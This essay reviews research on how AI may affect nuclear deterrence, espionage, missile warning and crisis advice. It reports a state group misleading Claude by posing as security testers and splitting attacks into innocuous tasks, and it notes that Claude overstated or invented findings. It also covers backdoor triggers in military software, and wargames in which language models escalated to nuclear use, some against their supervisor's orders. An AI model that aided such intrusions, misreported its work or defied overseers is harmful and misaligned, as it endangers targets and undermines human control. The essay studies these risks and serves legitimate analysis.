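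Space-based interceptors are the weakest part of President Trump's Golden Dome missile-defence programme. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. It would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars at the start, and more to replace satellites as they fell out of orbit. The paper also judges that Russia and China could easily deploy highly effective countermeasures. AI might reduce the cost of the constellation, but it wouldn't stop Russia and China from deploying those countermeasures.

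The timetable also favours the defender. Pimpale expects mesh tunnels, jammers and decoys to take months to deploy, and satellite constellations to take years. For the strike to work, the attacker would therefore have to hide the purpose of a very large building programme, for example by adding radar to commercial communication satellites. It would then have to keep secret an operation involving submarines, bombers, missiles and cyberattacks. Pimpale acknowledges both problems. The argument is best read as evidence that a sufficiently large and lasting AI lead could threaten a country's ability to retaliate, not that anyone is likely to gain such a lead.

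### The case that retaliation will survive

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote about AI and mutual assured destruction in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence, whether through better tracking, attacks on command networks or missile defence. In a later interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)* (80000_Hours, 2026), they still take the opposite view seriously, because a country that could disarm its rivals would have unmatched power to threaten and coerce them.

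Horowitz is more tentative and calls the effect of AI surveillance on retaliation unclear. Besides the difficulty of hitting a launcher that has moved, he points out that an attacker would have to track every launcher at once across a large country while the enemy tried to hide them. So many things could go wrong that he expects an attacker to hesitate.

Experience in war supports this caution. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they descended, and the debris confused the software of the American Patriot missile defence system. Fetter and Sankaran report that engineers had to make eleven changes before the system could work against these missiles. An attacker in a nuclear war would have no time for such corrections. Patriot did not use machine learning, but the same problem can arise when any software encounters something its designers did not foresee.

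For the United States, Russia and probably China, the practical objections are stronger than the case that a disarming strike could succeed, at least over the next decade. These countries have large territories or quiet submarines, and enough money to adapt. Lieber and Press's argument is stronger for smaller nuclear powers. North Korea has fewer launchers, fewer roads and less ability to counter American sensors, and the Pentagon has funded research on using machine learning to spot its launch preparations. Even against North Korea, an attacker would need to be almost certain of success, because a few surviving missiles could hit Seoul or Tokyo.

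### How fear changes nuclear forces

A government can fear a disarming strike without believing that one would work, if it thinks that the risk is growing or that its rival might overestimate the chances of success. According to Rodriguez's summary of their interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy warn that AI could cause arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times even if it never undermines deterrence.

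One response to better tracking is to build more launchers. If each launcher has a probability q of being destroyed in an attack, a government that wants ten to survive on average needs 10/(1 − q) of them. That is 100 launchers if q is 0.9, 200 if it is 0.95, and 1,000 if it is 0.99. As q rises, each further increase of the same size requires a larger number of additional launchers. Because of the security dilemma, the rival may respond by building more missiles of its own.

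Dispersing forces is quicker. A government can keep launchers on the roads and more submarines at sea even in peacetime, which makes a surprise attack much harder but also creates more chances for accidents and theft. If the government waits until a crisis to disperse its forces, its rival may think it is preparing to attack.

A third response is to launch on warning. This protects even weapons that the enemy has located, but it makes a false warning far more dangerous. A government might also attack the satellites it thinks are tracking its launchers. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* notes that systems combining several sensors depend heavily on data networks and satellite links, which become weak points. Disrupting them could hide the launchers again, but the other side might see the disruption as the start of a nuclear attack.

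There is historical evidence that states respond in these ways to surveillance and missile defences. The Soviet Union moved its submarines into defended home waters partly because the US Navy was following them. When the United States placed a missile-defence system in South Korea to protect it from North Korea, China objected that the system's radar might help distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys. Fetter and Sankaran think Russia and China probably developed long-range hypersonic gliders, which fly below the reach of some American interceptors, mainly to get past missile defences. They consider these weapons stabilising because a state confident that its retaliation would get through has less reason to build more missiles or launch early.

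It is less clear whether AI has already produced such reactions. Pentagon reports put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and above 600 by 2024, and satellite images in 2021 revealed about 300 new silos. China also appears to be moving towards launch on warning, allegedly in part, Pimpale writes, because it fears an American first strike. But that fear could come from accurate missiles and missile defences as much as from AI, and China may also want a larger arsenal for a conflict over Taiwan or for prestige. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) attributes the American, Chinese and Russian build-ups to perceived gaps in deterrence and does not name AI tracking as a cause. No public evidence ties any of these responses specifically to AI.

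The same sensors can also reduce fear. Large groups of small satellites are harder to destroy than a few big ones, so they can make warning and communication more reliable in a crisis. They can also help states count each other's missiles and check compliance with treaties, which reduces the need for worst-case guesses. Horowitz expects states that are confident in their ability to retaliate to take fewer dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Reassurance is difficult, though, because a state that can track its rival's launchers or submarines has a strong reason to keep this secret. If the rival found out, it would change its routes, codes and disguises. Governments therefore have to guess how much their rivals can see, and may be too confident or too fearful about the safety of their own forces.

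## Espionage, counterintelligence and what rivals know of each other

Governments also have to guess how well a rival's army would fight and how much its leaders would sacrifice to win. Many scholars regard wrong guesses about these things as a main cause of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gave two reasons why rational leaders might fight even though a settlement would leave both sides better off. One is the commitment problem behind preventive war. The other is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it.

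Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A thinks it would win a war with probability a, while B puts A's chance of winning at b. War would cost them cA and cB. A will not settle for less than a − cA, and B will not give up more than b + cB, so a settlement that both prefer to war exists only if

a − b ≤ cA + cB.

If A and B are dividing something worth 1, a war would leave each 0.1 worse off, and A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 while B puts A's chance at 0.4, then A demands a share of at least 0.6 and B offers at most 0.5, so they fight. If both put A's chance at 0.55, they can agree on any share for A between 0.45 and 0.65.

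The two sides can't close the gap just by talking. Weak states gain by claiming to be strong, so a rival has little reason to believe any state's claim of strength, even a true one. A state could prove its strength by showing its weapons and plans, but this would help its rival counter them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, thought deliberate Japanese secrecy might have been part of the reason. Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally, had a better idea of what the army could do.

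Espionage can narrow the gap because it does not require trusting what the rival says. However, rivals are nearly always uncertain about each other and rarely fight. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compared explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, the effect of better intelligence on war should be visible only across many disputes.

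### Reconnaissance satellites and war

In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs had helped to show that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that satellites ended the shortage of intelligence that had marked the early Cold War.

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) tested whether such knowledge prevents wars. They compiled data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites between 1950 and 2010 and, for each pair of states, counted the militarised disputes (cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another) that caused many casualties. These serious disputes were significantly less likely if either state had satellites, and the effect was strongest if both did. The result held after they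 allowed for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

Their explanation, summarised for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is that satellites collect intelligence openly. A country that discovers a human spy can arrest him, but it can do little about a satellite even when it knows one is overhead. A potential attacker therefore knows that its preparations are visible and that it has probably lost the advantage of surprise. The country that owns the satellite has less reason to strike preemptively, because it expects to see an attack coming.

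Few states owned satellites in those years, and many of those that did were rich and had nuclear weapons. Statistical controls can't rule out every other reason why these states suffered fewer serious attacks. The data also end before modern AI, so the study is evidence about open surveillance in general.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a hard case for the theory. A few weeks earlier, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority, a political science website, that Russia could not hide its build-up. They thought President Vladimir Putin might hesitate because of the size of the force Russia would need without surprise, but he invaded anyway. A single war cannot refute a statistical tendency, and Early and Gartzke had warned that satellites show what an army is doing but not why. Good intelligence about a rival also doesn't correct a leader's mistakes about his own forces. Trinkunas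 and Lin suggest that Putin was overconfident, or that his subordinates were afraid to tell him how unprepared the Russian army was.

### When being watched is dangerous

Transparency can also make a state easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but inspectors looking for banned weapons may learn where a base is weakly defended. If they learn too much, the monitoring state may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Suppose an agreement will hold only if inspectors have at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If any access that gives them more than a 40 per cent chance also exposes the country's command bunkers, no level of access will be acceptable to both sides.

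Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that guarded him, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. Saddam had good reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. He and his officials discuss this danger in captured recordings. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

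Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence of Saddam's motives, but it is harder to know whether inspections would have satisfied an American government that also wanted him out of power. The case does show that ordinary counterintelligence can look like preparation for aggression.

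Secrecy can also support deterrence by hiding weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed dangerously low stocks of war material. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. Inspections would have reduced the risk of a war through misjudgement, but they would also have shown a potential aggressor that Britain was less able to fight than it seemed.

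Jane Vaynman applied the same reasoning to new technology in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). AI lets states learn more from satellite images they already collect, without needing the other side's permission. However, AI may also make inspections more threatening to the state being inspected. Governments used to have a fair idea of which details to hide, but software might work out a military secret by combining several details that look harmless. The inspecting state could reassure the other side by showing exactly what its software can do, but that would reveal its own secrets.

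### Automated espionage

Skilled hackers are scarce, and AI can now do much of their work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and identified it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

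Human operators chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the target's network, searched for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. An operator reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then collected passwords, tested where they worked, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value, and an operator decided what to take.

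Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, finding and exploiting a weakness took one to four hours of machine time and two to ten minutes of human time. Extracting a database took another two to six hours of machine time and five to 20 minutes of human time. Even at the upper end of these ranges, one person could supervise both stages for 16 targets in an eight-hour day. The group mostly used freely available hacking tools, so its advantage came from speed and scale.

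Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It listed passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. An operator can check a password by trying it, but has no equally quick way to check a conclusion about a rival's war plans. Newer models may make fewer of these errors.

The account depends on one company, Anthropic, which could see only what its own model was doing. Its report contains no technical traces, such as server addresses, that outsiders could use to check who was responsible. Anthropic also uses the report to argue that defenders should use more AI, which it sells. But the report is embarrassing for Anthropic, since it describes how the group misled the company's product. It is good evidence that automated espionage is possible, but it does not show how common such espionage is or whether it has changed any government's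 view of a rival.

More hacking would not necessarily have the calming effect that Early and Gartzke found for satellites, because a hacker's access usually lasts only while the victim doesn't know about it. Secret intelligence can be dangerous when it reveals a rival's hidden weakness. In the earlier example, suppose that both states put A's chances at 0.5 until A's hackers find a flaw in B's air defences. A now puts its chances at 0.75, while B, unaware of this, still puts them at 0.5. The gap of 0.25 exceeds the combined cost of war, 0.2, so no settlement would satisfy both. A could close the gap by telling B about the flaw, but B would then repair it. Secret intelligence is stabilising when it reveals that B is stronger than it looked, because A then lowers its demands.

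### Mass analysis of open data

Governments can also learn a lot without breaking in anywhere. *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* (2021) counted at least 25 countries with some kind of remote-sensing satellite and noted that others could buy high-quality images from companies. Software like that used on drone footage can compare thousands of pictures of the same barracks and alert an analyst when the number of vehicles changes.

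This works better for routine activity than for rare events. An army moves its lorries every week, so a program has many examples to learn from, but it has very few of a country preparing a surprise attack.

Commercial satellite images let weaker states see more, but only while the supplier keeps selling. Iraq was buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. According to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, France then refused to sell any more, which left the United States with a temporary monopoly. Ukraine briefly lost access to some American commercial images in March 2025, when Washington suspended intelligence support.

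### Finding spies in surveillance data

Counterintelligence services have gained at least as much from the growth in data. An agent (a person who secretly passes on information) must eventually meet or contact the intelligence officer who handles him. Cameras, telephone networks and border checks record many of the movements involved, and software can search the records for people whose paths keep crossing.

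Suppose an intelligence officer working at an embassy in a city of 10 million meets an agent three times, in different places. If each resident has a one-in-1,000 chance of being near any one meeting by coincidence, about 10,000 people will have been near the first, about ten near the first two, and on average 0.01 near all three. Anyone whom phone or camera records place near all three is therefore worth investigating. In practice, some matches will be innocent, because colleagues and neighbours often cross paths, and a careful agent leaves his phone at home. But cameras may still recognise his face, and a government that stores the data can run the search years later.

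In 2018 Dawn Meyerriecks, a senior CIA technology official, said that about 30 countries no longer needed to follow the agency's officers on foot, because their cameras and wireless networks were good enough to track them. Three years later, the *New York Times* reported on a secret cable in which the CIA warned that rivals had killed, arrested or probably compromised dozens of its informants. The newspaper listed facial recognition and AI among the tools that rival services used, but in the cable the CIA also blamed its own carelessness. Both sides keep the details of such cases secret, so the public can't tell how many informants AI has exposed.

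Insider-threat software looks for spies among a government's own employees. It learns what files each person normally opens, copies and prints, and when, and flags unusual behaviour. In an agency with 50,000 employees and five spies, a program that flagged four of the spies and 1 per cent of everyone else would produce about 500 false suspects. Investigators have time to check them, unlike commanders who must decide whether to fire at a possible missile launcher. But false suspicion also does damage. In the 1960s the CIA's hunt for a Soviet mole wrecked the careers of loyal officers and hampered its work against the Soviet Union. The software may also never flag a spy who only memorises documents that he needs for his job.

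This data is also valuable to rivals. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. A rival could identify undercover officers by comparing such records with travel and telephone data, and software makes this otherwise slow work easy.

### Forgeries and planted secrets

Counterintelligence also includes feeding a rival false information. In a generative adversarial network, an early AI method, one program creates fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The two are trained against each other until the fakes become hard to detect. Vaynman expected such methods to help both concealment and detection, and thought it was uncertain which would be ahead at any given time.

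A government could also fill its own networks with invented plans and correspondence, which language models can write cheaply. Software that steals thousands of files and sorts them by apparent importance might rank a forgery at the top, whereas a human thief might notice that it was odd. False plans may deter an attack by exaggerating the state's strength, or make its own attack more effective by hiding its preparations.

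Once governments know that forgery is easy, they may also stop believing genuine evidence. That would be most harmful when the evidence is reassuring, such as intercepted orders showing that a rival's troop movements are only an exercise. How often governments have used AI to deceive foreign intelligence services is unknown, because a service that has been successfully deceived doesn't know it has anything to report.

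### Distrust of one's own systems

A state may also lose confidence in its own software. In data poisoning, an intruder adds false examples to the data a program learns from, such as pictures of missile launchers labelled as lorries. An intruder might also insert a hidden fault that does nothing until a particular signal or image activates it. Ordinary tests would not include the trigger, so a state that discovers an intruder in its network may be unable to prove that its software is sound.

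This doubt can restrain an attacker. Trinkunas and Lin point out that a government that distrusts its data may not trust AI to find all of a rival's nuclear forces. But doubt can also make a defender more willing to strike first, because a government that fears its command software will fail under attack expects to lose more if its rival attacks. If its expected loss from being attacked rises from 100 to 120, while its loss from striking first stays at 60, its strike threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A convincing rumour could have the same effect, even if the rival has planted nothing. There is no well-documented public case of a nuclear power raising its alert level for this reason.

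### One side visible, the other opaque

These tools are unlikely to benefit all states equally. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country with a free press and privately owned factories with one whose government controls the news and whose army runs the factories. The open country has fewer secrets to lose. If the closed one also watches its population closely, it can keep foreign spies out while it reads its rival's newspapers, company reports and legislative debates.

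The danger depends on what the closed state is hiding. If it is stronger than it looks, its rival will offer too little in a dispute and may end up in a war it did not want. But if it is weaker than it looks, its rival may build more weapons than it needs, which the closed state will then try to match. These dangers are partly offset because the closed state can see whether its open rival is planning an attack, and so has less cause for fear.

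The 1991 Gulf War shows the military value of knowing more than an opponent. American commanders could study the Iraqi army from space, while Iraq had lost its supply of images. But this imbalance did not cause the war, since Iraq invaded Kuwait before losing access. The claim that unequal knowledge makes war more likely still depends mainly on bargaining theory, because researchers have no good measure of how much one government knows about another.

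### Spying mistaken for preparation to attack

An intruder who can copy files from a military network can often also delete them or shut the system down. A government that discovers the intrusion can't tell which the intruder intends to do. In at least one break-in, the hacking group GTG-1002 created a hidden user account, and Anthropic found signs that the group passed its continuing access to other teams. In a military network, the same steps might be preparation for either long-term spying or an attack at the start of a war.

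The risk is greatest in networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap that the Carnegie Endowment considers a growing source of escalation. A spy who only wants to know where tanks are going might enter a network that also carries nuclear orders. Automation could make this more likely, because a program that explores networks by itself may reach systems its operators never meant to enter. Automation could also produce many intrusions at once, and a government that found thirty of them during a crisis might well conclude that a coordinated attack had begun.

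Surveillance aircraft create a similar problem. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, and the two countries disagreed about whether it had been in Iranian or international airspace. President Donald Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then cancelled them. The drone was remotely operated, and the shooting led to the crisis, but the case shows how a routine spying mission can bring two states close to open conflict.

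States have nevertheless discovered foreign hackers in their networks for decades without going to war over it. They expect to be spied on, and they spy on others. Mistaking espionage for an attack is therefore more plausible in a crisis, when both governments already fear an attack, than in peacetime.

### Software that outsiders cannot see

In the 1920s, governments could limit battleships by treaty without inspections, because ships took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. Military software has no such outward signs, so Horowitz expects governments to assume the worst about a rival's progress. Planners also have reason to overestimate a rival's software, since that mistake would only waste money, while underestimating it could lose a war.

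Governments may also misjudge who controls the technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the program that the private company DeepMind used to beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A government that reasons this way will count commercial breakthroughs as military ones.

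Uncertainty can also make a rival easier to reassure. Patell and Guest argue that a rival who doubts that AI could bring decisive power, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries, needs less convincing than one who is sure of both. Their argument is theoretical and concerns much more powerful AI than exists today. To know about a rival's current software rather than guess, a state often has to break into the rival's networks or recruit an insider. Breaking in may look like an attack, and surveillance is making recruitment harder.

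### How losing a source could change a crisis

Suppose state A has an informant on the general staff of state B. During a crisis, A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is planning an attack. Satellite images then show B's troops leaving their barracks. A believes there is a 90 per cent chance that the troops would do this if B were planning an attack, and a 30 per cent chance that they would do it otherwise, for instance for an exercise.

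In 1,000 such crises, B would be planning an attack in 100, and the troops would move in 90 of those. They would also move in 270 of the other 900, so when they move, the probability that B is planning an attack is 90/360, or 25 per cent. The informant now reports that there is no plan to attack. He would miss a real plan 20 per cent of the time and, when there was no plan, would correctly say so 90 per cent of the time. He would therefore report no plan in 18 of the 90 cases where B was planning an attack and in 243 of the 270 where it was not, so his report lowers the probability to 18/261, or about 7 per cent.

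If A's strike threshold is 20 per cent, as in the earlier example of a state with better targeting, the informant's report keeps A's estimate below it. Without him, A has only the satellite images, and its estimate is 25 per cent, which is above the threshold. B may have caught him because its surveillance software was good at finding spies, without knowing that he was helping to keep the peace.

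A must also interpret the spy's disappearance. If A thinks B would be twice as likely to arrest spies when preparing an attack, the 90 dangerous cases count double and the probability of an attack rises to 40 per cent (180/450). If B's software routinely catches spies, A learns little about B's plans from an arrest and the estimate stays near 25 per cent. Arrests may therefore be most alarming while such software is new and A doesn't yet know how good it is.

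Britain had a source of this kind in Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London. In 1983 he told the British how seriously Soviet leaders feared a Western attack, which satellites could not have revealed. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the Soviets misread the NATO exercise Able Archer that year as a sign of imminent attack. Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war.

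Losing sources has not always had such serious effects. China reportedly killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA informants between 2010 and 2012, and no war scare followed. China and the United States were not in a military crisis at the time, and there is no public evidence that any government has ever moved closer to a first strike because it lost informants.

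## AI in warning, intelligence analysis and crisis advice

Someone has to interpret the evidence that satellites and spies supply. If it points to a missile attack, a report has to get from a sensor to a head of government in the 10 to 40 minutes before the missiles arrive. AI could affect this process at four points.

The response to a possible missile attack starts with detection. An infrared satellite picks up heat, and software must distinguish a rocket's flame from a forest fire or sunlight on a cloud. The next step is classification, which means deciding whether the rocket is launching a satellite, flying a test or heading for a particular country. Analysts then assess intent, since a missile could be part of a planned attack, a warning shot or an accident. Finally, staff officers give the leader a list of options and perhaps a recommendation. Armed forces have used ordinary computers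 for detection and classification since the Cold War, and machine learning might do both better. Language models could now help with the later steps by summarising intelligence or drafting options.

The uncertainty in a warning can be lost before it reaches a leader. A program may estimate a 70 per cent chance that a flash is a missile, but if an officer reports only a "launch", the leader won't know there is a 30 per cent chance that it is something else.

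### What an alarm means

Real attacks are so rare that even an accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Over a billion such days, it would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

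The same alarm is much stronger evidence of an attack in a crisis. If the chance of attack rises to one in a thousand per day, a million days would include 990 detected attacks and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would indicate a 91 per cent chance of attack. A government with a strike threshold of 60 per cent would do nothing in peacetime but have reason to launch in the crisis, even though the equipment performed identically in both cases.

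The crisis figure depends on a guess about the rival, and frightened officials may guess too high. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because both sides are moving forces and watching for smaller signs. If false alarms become ten times as frequent, the 91 per cent falls to 50 per cent.

Checking a warning with a different kind of sensor can help a great deal. Ground radar detects missiles minutes after satellites detect their flames, because the missiles must first rise above the radar's horizon. The table assumes that radar detects 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000.

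| Evidence | Chance of attack in peacetime | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | 1% | 91% |
| Satellite alarm, radar sees nothing | 0.01% | 9% |
| Satellite alarm, radar confirms | 91% | 99.99% |

In the crisis, if operators wait a few minutes and the radar detects nothing, the estimated chance of attack falls from 91 to 9 per cent. But, as in the search for mobile launchers, this works only if the satellite and the radar make unrelated mistakes. If developers trained the software for both on the same simulated attacks, the radar might often repeat the satellite's error. If it did so half the time, a peacetime warning from both systems would mean a 2 per cent chance of attack, compared with 91 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated.

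### Petrov's decision

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983, had only minutes to decide. Just after midnight on 26 September, the Oko satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

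Petrov later explained that he had learned to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. The number of missiles alone was strong evidence of a false alarm. If only 1 per cent of real first strikes would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, then in the crisis example about 10 of the 990 real alarms would look like Petrov's, compared with 50 of the 100 false ones. The chance of attack would fall from 91 to about 17 per cent.

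A programmer could write a rule that treats very small attacks as suspicious, but would have to think of it beforehand. Petrov could draw on anything he knew, including the faults of the warning system. But he later admitted that he had not been certain, and his reasoning would not have exposed every false alarm. In November 1979, for example, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers found the mistake by checking directly with the satellite and radar stations.

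Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system, but that is hard to know. Petrov could not order a launch, and his superiors could also have seen that the radars had detected no missiles. But they would have had little time, and an officer's report that the attack was genuine would have made it harder for them to wait.

### Training data and deliberate deception

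No country has fired a nuclear missile at another, so software has no recordings of an attack to learn from. Developers have data from missile tests and space launches, which show what a single rocket looks like. For a mass launch, perhaps with the enemy jamming the sensors, they would have to rely on simulations. Horowitz warns that this raises the risk of flaws in the software. A simulation can include only what its designers foresee, and in 1983 the designers of Oko had evidently not allowed for that night's combination of sunlight and cloud.

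Testing cannot fully make up for this, because the errors that matter are rare. After ten years without a false alarm, a statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the system produces less than one false alarm every 1,200 days or about that. If the true rate were that high, an alarm in the crisis example would mean a 55 per cent chance of attack, rather than the 91 per cent that officers might assume.

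An opponent or a third party might also hack the software or feed its sensors false signals. A state planning a real attack would want to suppress the alarm, or to cause so many false alarms beforehand that officers stopped believing them. It would have little reason to fake a full-scale attack, which might provoke a real launch against it. A terrorist group or another country that wanted the two states to fight might see a reason to fake one. Deliberate deception also undermines the arithmetic, because a deceiver would trigger false alarms when officers were most likely to believe them, rather than at random.

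### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz fears that if officers trust the software completely, armed forces may employ fewer of them or leave them out of the process. But keeping an officer involved helps only if the officer is prepared to doubt the software. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

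Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a military version of the problem with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. After five practice rounds, each participant had ten attempts to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had seven or ten seconds to look at it. In most rounds they then received advice from a source described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was correct. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

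Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who had done better in the practice rounds were less likely to change their answers.

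Changing an answer isn't always a sign of bias, though. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to consider advice. The estimates for the best-informed people are also uncertain, since only 25 participants answered both test questions about AI correctly.

Military training might affect how people respond to advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers only a little over half as often as the civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to do so when the adviser was well tested, whereas the testing made almost no difference to the civilians.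 Even in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI 9 per cent of the time.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may help cadets decide when to trust it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft, since they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. Neither experiment reproduced the fatigue of a long night shift or the stakes of an alarm that might mean nuclear war, so both are better evidence about quick identification tasks than about missile warning.

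### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Trust in a technology also changes as people use it, and Horowitz describes three stages. At first, people overestimate the technology, and automation bias is most likely. Accidents and disappointments then make them distrust it, even as it improves. With enough experience, their expectations come to match its real performance, which he calls calibration.

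One example of overconfidence comes from the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after the batteries' automated systems misidentified the aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn say that both human and machine failures contributed, including an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

Too little trust in automated systems can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In missile warning, distrust could lead officers to ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. But Horowitz thinks a little too much doubt may be useful in missile warning because it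 guards against automation bias.

The three stages are a way of organising the problem, and no one has measured them for nuclear warning. Some technologies skip the early hype, and an accident can set adoption back. Calibration may also be unusually hard to reach in missile warning. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was right, and after a few hundred forecasts knows how far to trust the computer, but a warning officer may serve an entire career without seeing a real attack or a serious false alarm. Software updates add to the difficulty, because experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next.

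### Language models in simulated crises

Language models bring AI into the last step, the advice a leader receives. Researchers have tested how they might behave by having them play national leaders. In an influential early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) used five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, while another model described the consequences of their decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated at the start, sometimes with little warning. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear strikes. Those models are now obsolete, but in 2025 Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer ones, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning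 ability did not remove these problems.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 longer games played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models, or two copies of one, led rival nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, but did not have to act on them. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

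At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out nuclear strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
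| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column represent three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse.

None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

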